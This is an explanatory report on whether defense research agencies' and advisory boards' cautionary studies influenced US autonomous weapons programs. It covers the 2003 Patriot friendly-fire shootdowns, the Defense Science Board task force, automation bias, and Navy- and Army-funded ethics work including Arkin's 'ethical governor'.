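# Did internal cautionary studies by defense research agencies shape US autonomous weapons programs?

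## What the studies were and how one could change a weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has paid for research toward such weapons for decades. Since the early 2000s, its research offices and advisory boards have also paid for or written studies warning that the software may fail in ways nobody foresaw, that testers may have no good way to check it, and that it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrongful killing.

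It is hard to tell whether those warnings changed anything. The Pentagon's main rule on the subject is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which it issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023. Several of the studies came before it and raised some of the same concerns. But by then accidents had also happened, outside groups were campaigning, and the military had its own reasons to want clear rules.

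### The research agencies and the advisory boards

The Office of Naval Research, which Congress created in 1946, pays for science that the Navy and Marine Corps might use, much of it at universities. Its head is an admiral who reports to the Secretary of the Navy through an assistant secretary. The Army Research Office does similar work for the Army. It is part of the Army Research Laboratory, which also employs its own scientists, and both are in the Army's ordinary chain of command. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), created in 1958, reports to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Its program managers pay companies and universities to build prototypes, which a military service may then adopt or decline.

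None of these agencies manages the purchase of finished weapons. A program office in one of the military services does that, with a separate budget and leadership, and it doesn't have to respond to research reports. DARPA has somewhat more leverage than the others because it can require safeguards in the prototypes it pays for, but the service decides whether to keep them.

The advisory boards have no programs. The Defense Science Board, founded in 1956, works through task forces on questions that officials formally refer to it, according to the American Institute of Physics notice *Defense Science Board to Review Basic Research* (2010). Under its 2022 *DSB Charter*, it had up to 40 unpaid members and cost about $3.7 million a year to run. The Defense Innovation Board is smaller and drawn partly from business. It dates to April 2016, according to Air University's *Defense Innovation Board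 Approves Recommendations at Quarterly Meeting*.

Under the U.S. Code, unless a statute or the President provides otherwise, such boards serve "solely" to advise, and only the President or a federal officer may decide what to do with their recommendations. Under their charters, the boards also do not advise on individual procurements. The Department of Defense (2012) renewed the Defense Science Board with that limit in April 2012, the same year the board issued a major report on autonomy. The board could therefore advise the Pentagon to change how it tests software in general, but not advise the Navy against buying a particular missile. A board's report could change a single weapon only if an official adopted a general rule that covered it or chose to apply the report's general advice to that weapon.

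The secretary of defense, the deputy secretary or the under secretary for research sets the Defense Science Board's tasks, and the board's advice goes through the under secretary, who "may act" on it. In 2010 Ashton Carter, then the under secretary for acquisition, asked the board for a study of basic research. In November 2012, as deputy secretary, he issued the directive on autonomous weapons. When the same few people commission studies and sign policies, informal influence is quite plausible and leaves few written records.

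In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved a merger of the two boards, which the Department of War announced in *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). The new board's *Charter* (2026) still bars it from advising on individual purchases. In a later release, the department said it wanted one voice in place of "competing recommendations". A single board may well be faster, but there is no longer a second board to put a different view on the record.

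### Three kinds of weapon

The Pentagon classifies weapons by what the operator decides, with little regard to how sophisticated the machine is. The definitions below come from the Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, but no new text had become public by early December.

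Once activated, a **semi-autonomous** weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) includes "fire and forget" missiles in this category. One example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that switches on its own radar late in flight and homes in without further help. It counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot has picked the aircraft to attack and follows tactics that make the missile's radar likely to find only that aircraft.

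A **supervised autonomous weapon** selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can watch it and halt an engagement. The usual example is the Phalanx gun on Navy ships. In its automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each shot. The Patriot air-defense missile also has an automatic mode. The directive treats supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones.

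The standard example of an unsupervised autonomous weapon is the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that circles over an area, detects enemy radar transmitters and dives into them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. There is a decent case for dropping "arguably", because the operator chooses an area and a kind of target, and under the 2023 directive a general class of targets is not a "specific target group".

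A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, while "any tank of this model" is not. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a drone swarm is sent against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time it arrives. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one.

A change in operating rules can also move a weapon from one category to another without any change to its hardware. Anduril, a defense company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises and can intervene. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to attack. Just Security concludes that users operate the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon, although it could be an autonomous one. The effects of a warning could therefore appear only in the rules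 for using a weapon.

### Where a warning could take effect

Procurement begins with a requirement, a statement of what the weapon must do, usually written by one of the military services. A study's warning could add a single line to the requirement, for instance that a drone must turn back when it loses its radio link. It could also reduce funding, if the service asks Congress for less money or Congress refuses part of the request, or it could affect approval. Some autonomous weapons need senior review, an extra approval by top Pentagon officials, both when formal development begins and when the weapon is fielded. For the largest programs, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when officials commit to engineering a real product. A weapon is fielded when troops can use it in operations, even if it is nominally a prototype.

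The people who make these choices change often. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Even if program offices had already accepted a study's findings, the new manager may still need to be convinced.

**Testing** includes verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need. Engineers run developmental tests while the design can still change. Ordinary troops then try the weapon under realistic conditions in operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a senior official outside the program offices, approves the test plans for major programs. By law, a major program may not move past low-rate production until its initial operational testing is complete, which gives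 testers power over at least the big programs. A warning about software that behaves unpredictably could lead them to add trials against an enemy who jams or deceives the sensors, or to repeat trials after each software update.

**Doctrine** here includes the training, tactics and operating rules that tell troops how to use the equipment they have. The services write most of it, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues doctrine for joint operations, and the regional and functional commanders apply it. A warning can take effect fastest through doctrine because nothing has to be redesigned, but the change can also be reversed fastest. A commander who restricts a weapon's automatic mode can restore it within days, whereas removing a physical safeguard takes a contract.

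### Cautionary to what degree?

A cautionary study is a report, written or funded inside the defense establishment, that identifies risks of autonomy. Most of these studies also urge more autonomy. The Defense Innovation Board's job under its *Charter* (2020) was to help "accelerate innovation adoption", so its warnings came from people whose task was to promote new technology. In its 2016 study of autonomy, the Defense Science Board likewise called on the Pentagon to move faster, but also discussed at length why commanders might be unable to trust the results.

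A board can favor autonomous systems and still warn honestly about their risks, but this makes the influence of its warnings harder to trace. Suppose a board recommends buying more autonomous systems and testing them better, and the Pentagon then buys more of them. The board may have influenced that decision, but its warning did not. If the Pentagon also improves testing, the reason may still be unclear, because officials might pay for better testing to make weapons safer, to get them approved sooner, or both. It is therefore more useful to trace a particular warning separately from the report that contained it.

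### Four tests of influence

- **Timing.** The study must come before the decision, and early enough for the people deciding to have used it. Drafts and briefings count as well as the published version.
- **A documented path.** Some record should connect the two: a citation, a briefing, a study author who joined the drafting team.
- **A specific match in content.** The decision should contain something distinctive from the study. "Keep humans responsible" is too common an idea to prove anything.
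- **Weak rival explanations.** Other causes, such as an accident, a campaign or pressure from Congress, should do a poor job of explaining the same decision.

Suppose the Army is developing an armed ground robot. In March 2030, a laboratory team reports that the robot's camera mistakes farm tractors for armored vehicles when the ground is hotter than 40°C. The team recommends that the robot hold its fire above this temperature until an operator confirms the target. In May 2031, the program office adds that requirement.

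The timing fits because the requirement came fourteen months after the report. It would not fit if a draft from 2029 already contained the same rule. The evidence for a path from the report to the requirement is good if the office's file cites the report, and fairly good if a member of the laboratory team helped write the requirement. The match is excellent because few other people would have arrived at 40°C. If the office had written only that "operators shall maintain oversight", the match would be almost worthless as evidence.

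Suppose there is also a rival explanation, an accident in January 2031 in which a robot fires on a tractor during an exercise. The investigators recommend that an operator confirm every target. The accident probably explains why the office acted that spring and not earlier. It does not explain the temperature limit, which the investigators never mentioned and which is more sensibly credited to the laboratory.

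Some rival explanations are much broader than an accident. Sherman (2022), in *Fighting in the Future Tense*, attributes American development of autonomous weapons, despite growing objections abroad, to a conflict between the norms of global governance and those of military security cultures. If that is right, that conflict set the general direction, and a study could at most adjust the details. The tests can still detect such adjustments, but they are less good at measuring how much an adjustment mattered.

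### Three uses of research

A report can have influence even if no official reads it and changes course. Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use research, listed seven meanings of "use" in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). Later writers commonly reduce them to three.

Research can change a decision, as in the robot example. It can also give officials new concepts and worries that influence their decisions years later, often without the researchers hearing about it. Weiss called this "enlightenment" and thought it was perhaps the most common way social science reaches policy. She saw a risk in it, because wrong or outdated findings spread the same way. Officials can also use research to justify a decision they have already made. Weiss described a related tactic in which an agency points to ongoing research as a reason not to act yet, and an agency could use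 an ethics grant this way.

These uses leave different evidence. A changed decision should do well on all four tests. Changed thinking usually does badly on the documented path, because people forget where they picked up an idea, and the best evidence may be a new term that spreads through official documents. Justification can mislead because officials went looking for a study that supported their position, so the citation and the match can both be perfect. Only the timing distinguishes this from real influence, and only if someone can tell when the officials made up their minds.

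### What secrecy hides

People outside the government often cannot tell whether a study changed a weapon. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, allows agencies to withhold internal drafts and advice as well as classified papers. Some of the studies themselves are also unavailable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Science Board* list of reports includes only the executive summary of "Countering Autonomy", from September 2020. The merged board held a three-day closed meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, in May 2026, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026).

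Public information about the weapons is also limited. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed, or is developing, lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security found no reports that the US military had authorized fully autonomous offensive weapons, and no direct Pentagon statement that it had not deployed them. A 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report to the congressional defense committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons.

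Secrecy skews the evidence in two directions. Outsiders can compare a published study with a published directive, and they will tend to credit the study with shaping the directive even when a secret accident report or test result mattered more. They will also miss successes. If a classified warning led a program manager to drop an autonomous mode before anyone announced it, the public record would not show that the mode had ever been planned.

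## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In less than two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Between those accidents, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. These incidents are unusually well documented. British and American investigators published summaries, a Defense Science Board task force spent ten months on the causes, and a team at the Army Research Laboratory studied them for years. But most of that work came after the deaths, so the accidents may have done more than a study to prompt a change that followed it.

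### How Patriot decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van. In the van, a small crew watches tracks, which are the radar's running records of objects in the sky. Software sorts each track into a category such as aircraft or ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, the operator must authorize each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it, so in that mode it is a supervised autonomous weapon.

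John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where mistakes are easier to make. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

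In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step, so the Army used Patriot's automatic mode. It was very pleased with the mode, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on the risks of automated air defense and urged system and training developers to be careful with the mode, but by his account he "got nowhere".

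In 2003 Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but the Defense Science Board (2005) notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. In both fatal incidents, the crews believed they were shooting at a missile.

### The three incidents

Just before midnight GMT on March 22, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a code, but it received no answer. With about one minute to decide, the crew fired.

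Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The British figure probably deserves more weight because the RAF's board of inquiry had witness statements from both countries. However, the two figures may measure different parts of the engagement.

The RAF board found eight contributory factors. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world, so they were broad enough to match a descending jet. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board used "autonomous" to describe this isolation from the wider network, not the battery's firing mode.

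The track would probably have been reclassified if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. But the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failed transponder and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British explanation is more convincing because transponders sometimes fail, and a firing procedure should be able to cope when one does.

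On March 24, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, AP reported. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and the radar had identified the plane as hostile. If so, there may have been nobody at the screen to notice the error, no matter how much time the battery had to respond. The pilot, in turn, mistook the battery for an Iraqi one. Another F-16 pilot, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, complained that Patriot crews "were locking us up on a regular basis", which suggests many more near misses than official incidents.

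The third incident killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk on April 2. In his last email home, he had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns, UPI (2003) reported. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command center, which recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was the missile's target. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command center ordered two launches.

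Hawley gave a different account in 2017. After the Tornado was lost, some units had put their launchers on standby so that a battery could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. On April 2, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

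In both accounts the system reported a ballistic missile, but they differ on whether anyone ordered a launch. Unlike Central Command's summary, Hawley's version at least explains how a radar could report a ballistic missile where there was only a much slower jet. If he is right, the crew had added a safeguard after the first accident, and then one officer removed it without realizing what would happen. Central Command decided against discipline, though Hawley says an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer.

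### The Defense Science Board task force

The acting under secretary for acquisition co-sponsored the task force. According to the Defense Science Board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005), the task force had to assess Patriot's performance in Iraq, including its logistics, doctrine, training and equipment, and to understand the causes of all the friendly-fire incidents. It also had to judge whether the Army could build the lessons into Patriot's planned successor. Retired Marine general Michael Williams and William Delaney of MIT Lincoln Laboratory led the work from August 2003 to June 2004. The full report is classified, but the board published a short summary in January 2005.

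The task force called Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The task force also described three failings behind the friendly-fire incidents.

The encrypted form of IFF, known as Mode 4, had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the members were "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. Air defense systems also did not share what they detected. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", although people assumed that it shared a common picture with Navy ships and radar planes. Finally, Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few missiles and a great many friendly aircraft.

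The task force used simple arithmetic to show why accidents were likely. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and there were about 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery observed every flight once, there were about 2.5 million occasions on which a battery could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Two shootdowns in 2.5 million is less than one per million. No battery covered the whole theater, but even with a tenth as many observations, the rate would be about 1 in 120,000. Some individual faults were much more common. Earlier tests had already revealed misclassified tracks and unanswered IFF challenges, but it was rarer for enough faults to coincide to destroy an aircraft.

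Hawley (2007) reports that two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Only about 1 friendly flight in 20,000 ended in a shootdown, but friendly aircraft made up a large share of the engagements because there were only nine real missiles to shoot at. The task force put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1.

In a war with the same error rate per flight but 90 enemy missiles and 4,100 friendly flights, the expected number of friendly aircraft shot down would be 0.2, or about 0.2% of all engagements. An automatic mode would look quite reasonable in that war.

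The observations were not independent, which is one weakness of the multiplication. No battery gets a reply from a dead transponder, and two batteries made the same mistake about the F/A-18. Each additional battery therefore adds less risk than the calculation implies, but agreement between two batteries should also reassure commanders less.

The task force recommended fixing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and connecting the air defense systems properly. It also wanted operators to have more oversight and control of their batteries, with new software, displays and training to support them. An unclassified extract quoted by Hawley (2007) calls for crews to practice on confusing scenarios "that contain unbriefed surprises".

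### Why human supervision failed

In early 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. He described a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team reviewed the investigations, interviewed people and watched crews train, then briefed Vane in October 2004.

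They concluded that much of the responsibility lay with decisions made years before the war. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left operators to deal with the rest, without checking whether people could do that job. Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but crew training had not included this information. The Army's own board of inquiry said that training consisted of "rote drills" and considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

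The team also found automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without checking them, even when other information should raise doubts. This bias tends to get worse when the system works well, because long periods without errors make checking feel pointless.

Hawley (2017) argues that supervision is difficult even for people who know about automation bias. Nobody stays alert for hours when nothing unusual is happening. An operator who has only been watching needs time to understand the situation, and a Patriot operator may have less than a minute. Operators who rarely control a system by hand also lose the skill to do so. More automation can therefore require more training, though the Army had reduced both training and crew experience after 1991. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if it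 has a button to stop the shot. This is a serious problem for the 2012 directive, which treats supervised air defenses more leniently than other autonomous weapons.

Automation bias does not fully explain the Tornado shootdown, however. The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol, the aircraft did not answer the IFF challenge, and a missing data link kept the crew from seeing the wider air picture. A skeptical crew might have waited, which would probably have saved the aircraft, but it would have had little evidence that the machine was wrong. Giving operators more control will not help much unless they also get better information, and the laboratory's recommendations covered both.

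Hawley would keep automatic modes, because operators who insist on checking everything could be overwhelmed in a large missile attack. Too little trust in the machine could be as deadly as too much. His main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it had few points at which an operator could influence an engagement without taking it over completely.

### What changed afterward

Operating rules changed first, beginning with the use of standby. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Ballistic missile attacks often leave too little time to get approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

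By December 2004, the U.S. Army had also added satellite radios at battalion command posts and improved the software that identifies and classifies objects, according to its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. A later upgrade added a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from firing until an operator explicitly consents. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the control as a replacement for the improvised standby practice.

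The Army also tested a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, modeled on the combat information centers of Navy cruisers. The center would move firing decisions from the two people in a battery's van to a team with a fuller picture of the airspace.

To improve identification, the British recommended changing the Tornado's transponder so that any failure would trigger a cockpit warning. They also wanted every aircraft's IFF checked after takeoff. The United States was already developing a successor to Mode 4, and Navy engineers briefed the task force on it in February 2004.

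Training changed least. Crews began practicing on incidents like those of 2003 and learning how to question the system's classifications. Hawley's team also ran a trial course in which an operational unit practiced difficult cases with expert instructors. Other units can now acquire the extra training equipment, but Hawley wrote in 2011 that the Army had done little to follow up on the new teaching method, which his team considered more important. In 2017 he reported that courses were not much longer than before and that soldiers still moved on before becoming proficient.

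He had earlier described one reason for the difference. If an operational test reveals a hardware fault, the program manager must produce a plan to fix it, and an independent evaluator checks progress. If the test shows that crews are badly trained, the evaluator can tell the training command but cannot make it respond. The Army therefore had no way to act on warnings about people that was as reliable as its process for equipment.

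Hawley (2007) wrote that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that cause them, were still "all-too-frequent" during a 2006 trial of new Patriot software. His team came under heavy pressure to approve the software and leave the problems for later. The formal request to release it mostly omitted the human errors. A few years later, the Pentagon's chief tester, Michael Gilmore, said that Patriot needed more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley said that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

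Evidence from later wars is less direct. In August 2024 Ukraine lost an F-16 during a Russian attack. The Kyiv Independent (2024) reported that US officials thought a Patriot was unlikely to have hit it. A Wall Street Journal column, relayed by Oliynyk (2025) in *WSJ*, blamed a Patriot without a working data link. Ukraine has not confirmed that explanation.

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter, not a ground-based system, probably hit them.

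In a more relevant accident in December 2024, the Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting and narrowly missed another. Seck (2025) reported in *Five minutes of chaos* that investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. A cruiser has the kind of command team that the Army wanted to copy for Patriot, so having such a team is not enough to prevent these accidents.

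### Did the studies or the deaths force the changes?

The studies came too late to explain the earliest changes. Units used standby and the Air Force restricted firing within days of the accidents. By July 2003 an Army lessons-learned briefing recommended that crews operate Patriot manually, according to Government Executive. The task force first met the following month. In October 2003 the Army briefed the task force on a development plan that already included a response to the lessons of Iraq. The satellite radios and software improvements of 2004 may well have come from that plan.

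In the documented exchanges, information mostly went from the Army to the task force. The task force's government adviser came from the Army office in charge of Patriot and gave many of the first briefings. In April 2004 the members also reviewed a lessons-learned briefing from the Army. The task force may have influenced the Army in return, but the unclassified summary contains no evidence that it did.

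The influence of Hawley's laboratory is much easier to trace. A general requested the research, his successor extended it, and the team helped the Army develop new procedures and test the software. Most of this evidence comes from Hawley himself, who had an interest in the outcome, but he spends more time on what the Army ignored than on his team's influence.

The Army briefing, the task force and the laboratory all recommended more operator control, so that recommendation is too general to link a later change to any one of them. Weapon Safe matches their advice, but it matches the crews' own standby practice even better. The task force's request for "unbriefed surprises" in training is more distinctive. If the Army had adopted it fully, crews should have become better at handling unexpected events, but such events were still causing trouble in tests in 2017. The best match for the laboratory's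 advice is the trial course, which the Army adopted only in part.

The deaths are a strong rival explanation, and Hawley's 1992 paper strengthens it. He gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns, and a senior technical specialist on that inquiry told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". The Army had therefore heard essentially the same warning from Hawley 11 years before the accidents and had not acted on it. General Vane backed the later research, but he asked for it because of the shootdowns. Exercises and tests had also revealed the identification problems long before 2003.

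The deaths therefore best explain why the Army acted at all. The laboratory probably influenced some details, especially in operating procedures and the trial course. The task force's separate influence is harder to find because the Army had already heard most of the same advice from its own people.

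## Ethics studies for the Navy and Army research offices, 2006–2009

Within a few years of the Army's Patriot missile system killing friendly airmen, military research offices were paying scholars to study future robots and drones that would select and attack people by themselves. In July 2006 the Army Research Office began funding Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. The Office of Naval Research paid a group at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) for a report on the ethics of military robots, which the group finished in December 2008. Meanwhile John Canning, an engineer at the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory in Virginia, proposed that armed machines attack weapons and leave any decision to target people to a human operator.

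These efforts were not independent of one another. Arkin spoke at Dahlgren in September 2007, and the Cal Poly group thanked both him and Canning for their help. If an idea common to these efforts later appeared in an official document, it would be hard to tell which one it came from.

### The Navy-funded report

The Pentagon's 2007 roadmap for unmanned systems, which looked ahead to 2032, did not contain the word "ethics". Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, set out to fill that gap, though they wrote that they did not want to "encumber" research. Patrick Lin and Keith Abney are philosophers, and George Bekey founded the robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California. They sorted the risks into six groups:

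- Legal: it may be unclear whom to punish for a wrongful killing, and a robot might refuse an order.
- Just war: leaders may go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers will die, and the rules of engagement may be too vague to program.
- Technical: a robot may confuse civilians with fighters, contain undiscovered software errors, or fall to hackers.
- Human and robot: soldiers may trust each other less when a robot is recording them, and local people may resent being policed by machines.
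- Societal: other countries will copy the technology, and weaker enemies may turn to more desperate tactics.
- Other and future: these range from robot rights to the possibility that the military would use ethics research as cover.

Vague rules of engagement can be hard to program into a robot. They tell soldiers to minimize harm to civilians, but a program may need a specific limit on civilian deaths. Lin and colleagues asked whether a robot may kill one high-ranking fighter if five civilians will also die. No law or rule gives a figure, and officers normally settle such questions case by case.

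There had also been accidents. In October 2007 a semi-autonomous South African cannon malfunctioned and killed nine friendly soldiers. In April 2008 reporters wrote that the Army had grounded its machine-gun-armed SWORDS robots in Iraq after some aimed at American troops without a command. Later reports denied this but confirmed malfunctions in earlier testing. These incidents could explain later caution just as well as an ethics report could.

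### Rules, learning or both

Lin and colleagues compared three ways to make a robot behave ethically. In a top-down design, engineers program the robot with a moral theory or a set of rules. This makes the robot's principles explicit, but rules can conflict, and nobody can write one for every situation. Calculating which action has the best consequences avoids conflicting rules, but the robot has to predict far too much and may not finish in time.

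In a bottom-up design, the robot learns from trial, error and feedback, roughly as a child does. It can adapt to situations its designers did not foresee. But these systems work best with a single clear goal, which is rare on a battlefield, and a neural network usually cannot explain its choices. They are also unpredictable almost by definition, because if engineers knew what a robot would learn, they could program it directly.

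The group preferred a hybrid, in which fixed rules constrain a robot that also learns. They compared the result to a good soldier's character, fierce toward enemies and gentle toward comrades, and borrowed the idea from Aristotle's account of virtue as a habit acquired through practice. They admitted that nobody could build this yet and suggested that, in the meantime, robots be programmed for narrow missions with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. That was much more useful to an engineer than the advice about virtue, but it did not supply the missing numbers.

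### Responsibility and the rush to market

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon. Lin and colleagues were less pessimistic. They thought the military could simply declare the commanding officer responsible, but found this too crude, because the manufacturer or the procurement officer might deserve the blame if poor testing had let a design fault through.

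Civil law already has ways to divide responsibility. A court can find one party 10% responsible for an injury and another 90%, and a person who appoints an agent is normally bound by what the agent agrees to. The group thought that courts might eventually treat advanced robots somewhat like children, who have some legal standing but not full responsibility. These comparisons work better for compensation than for punishment, because damages can be divided among several parties but a court-martial needs a person who did something wrong. The group left the problem of punishment open and called for more work on the chain of responsibility.

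The group was more definite about the dangers of haste. In 2000, Congress had set goals for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The group feared that such deadlines would produce a "rush to market", with badly designed robots whose faults would be discovered only after the robots had killed someone. They called this the first-generation problem. They proposed a long series of increasingly realistic tests, followed by gradual deployment, but conceded that no test program could find every error in millions of lines of code.

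Under their standard, the military could deploy a robot once tests showed that its mistakes were, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. This average doesn't account for how often the weapon fires. If soldiers and robots both hit the wrong person once in 1,000 engagements, but robots fight in ten times as many, the robots will kill ten times as many people by mistake. Robots with the same software are also likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions, as two Patriot batteries did with the F/A-18 in 2003.

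The group ended with eight conclusions. Most call for more research, careful testing or less secrecy, but one contains specific restrictions that a program office could have adopted. The military could confine lethal robots to a "kill box", an area of heavy fighting that civilians have presumably left. It could let the robots target only machines or weapons, give them only nonlethal weapons at first, or leave out any self-defense function so that they can risk holding fire. The group rejected a pause in development because they thought most of the dangers were not imminent enough to justify one.

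### How the "ethical governor" would decide

Arkin's project had a more practical aim. Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, told the Army that he had surveyed opinion on lethal robots and built an artificial "conscience" for one. Its central part was the ethical governor, which he named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between a drone's ordinary control software and its weapons. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor checks it in stages:

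1. A person must already have authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need for the attack.
2. The governor turns sensor data, maps and intelligence into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone". It must also be confident enough that the target is an enemy.
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single match blocks the attack.
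4. It then checks a list of obligations, which are orders to engage certain kinds of target. If none applies, it blocks the attack.
5. Finally, it looks for a weapon and a release point that would not harm civilians too much, given the importance of the target. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

Let *D(w, p)* be the expected collateral damage from weapon *w* at release point *p*, and let *L(n)* be the most damage the rules allow for a target of importance *n*. The governor permits an attack only if no prohibition is true, at least one obligation is true, and some available combination of weapon and release point satisfies *D(w, p) ≤ L(n)* without breaking a prohibition.

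The drone holds fire by default, so it would never fire if it had no obligations in its memory. But if someone forgets to enter a prohibition, the governor cannot enforce it. Changing the stored laws of war requires permission from two people, while the rules of engagement can change with each mission. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason to the operator.

### A convoy near a hospital

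Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs finds an enemy convoy in a zone where the drone may attack. A hospital is close by to the west, a crowded apartment building is to the north and a parked taxi is to the south. The control software proposes an attack.

The convoy is inside the zone, so no prohibition applies, and the drone has an obligation to engage enemy convoys. The governor therefore moves on to choosing a weapon. In the team's hypothetical figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while the Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and could harm civilians only up to 20 feet away.

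The governor tries the bomb first because it is the most effective. It rejects release points that would damage the hospital, which the laws of war protect. It also rejects points that would damage the apartment building, because the target is not important enough to justify so many deaths. It then finds a point that spares both buildings. Someone in the taxi may still die, but the rules allow a low level of civilian harm for this target, so the governor permits the attack.

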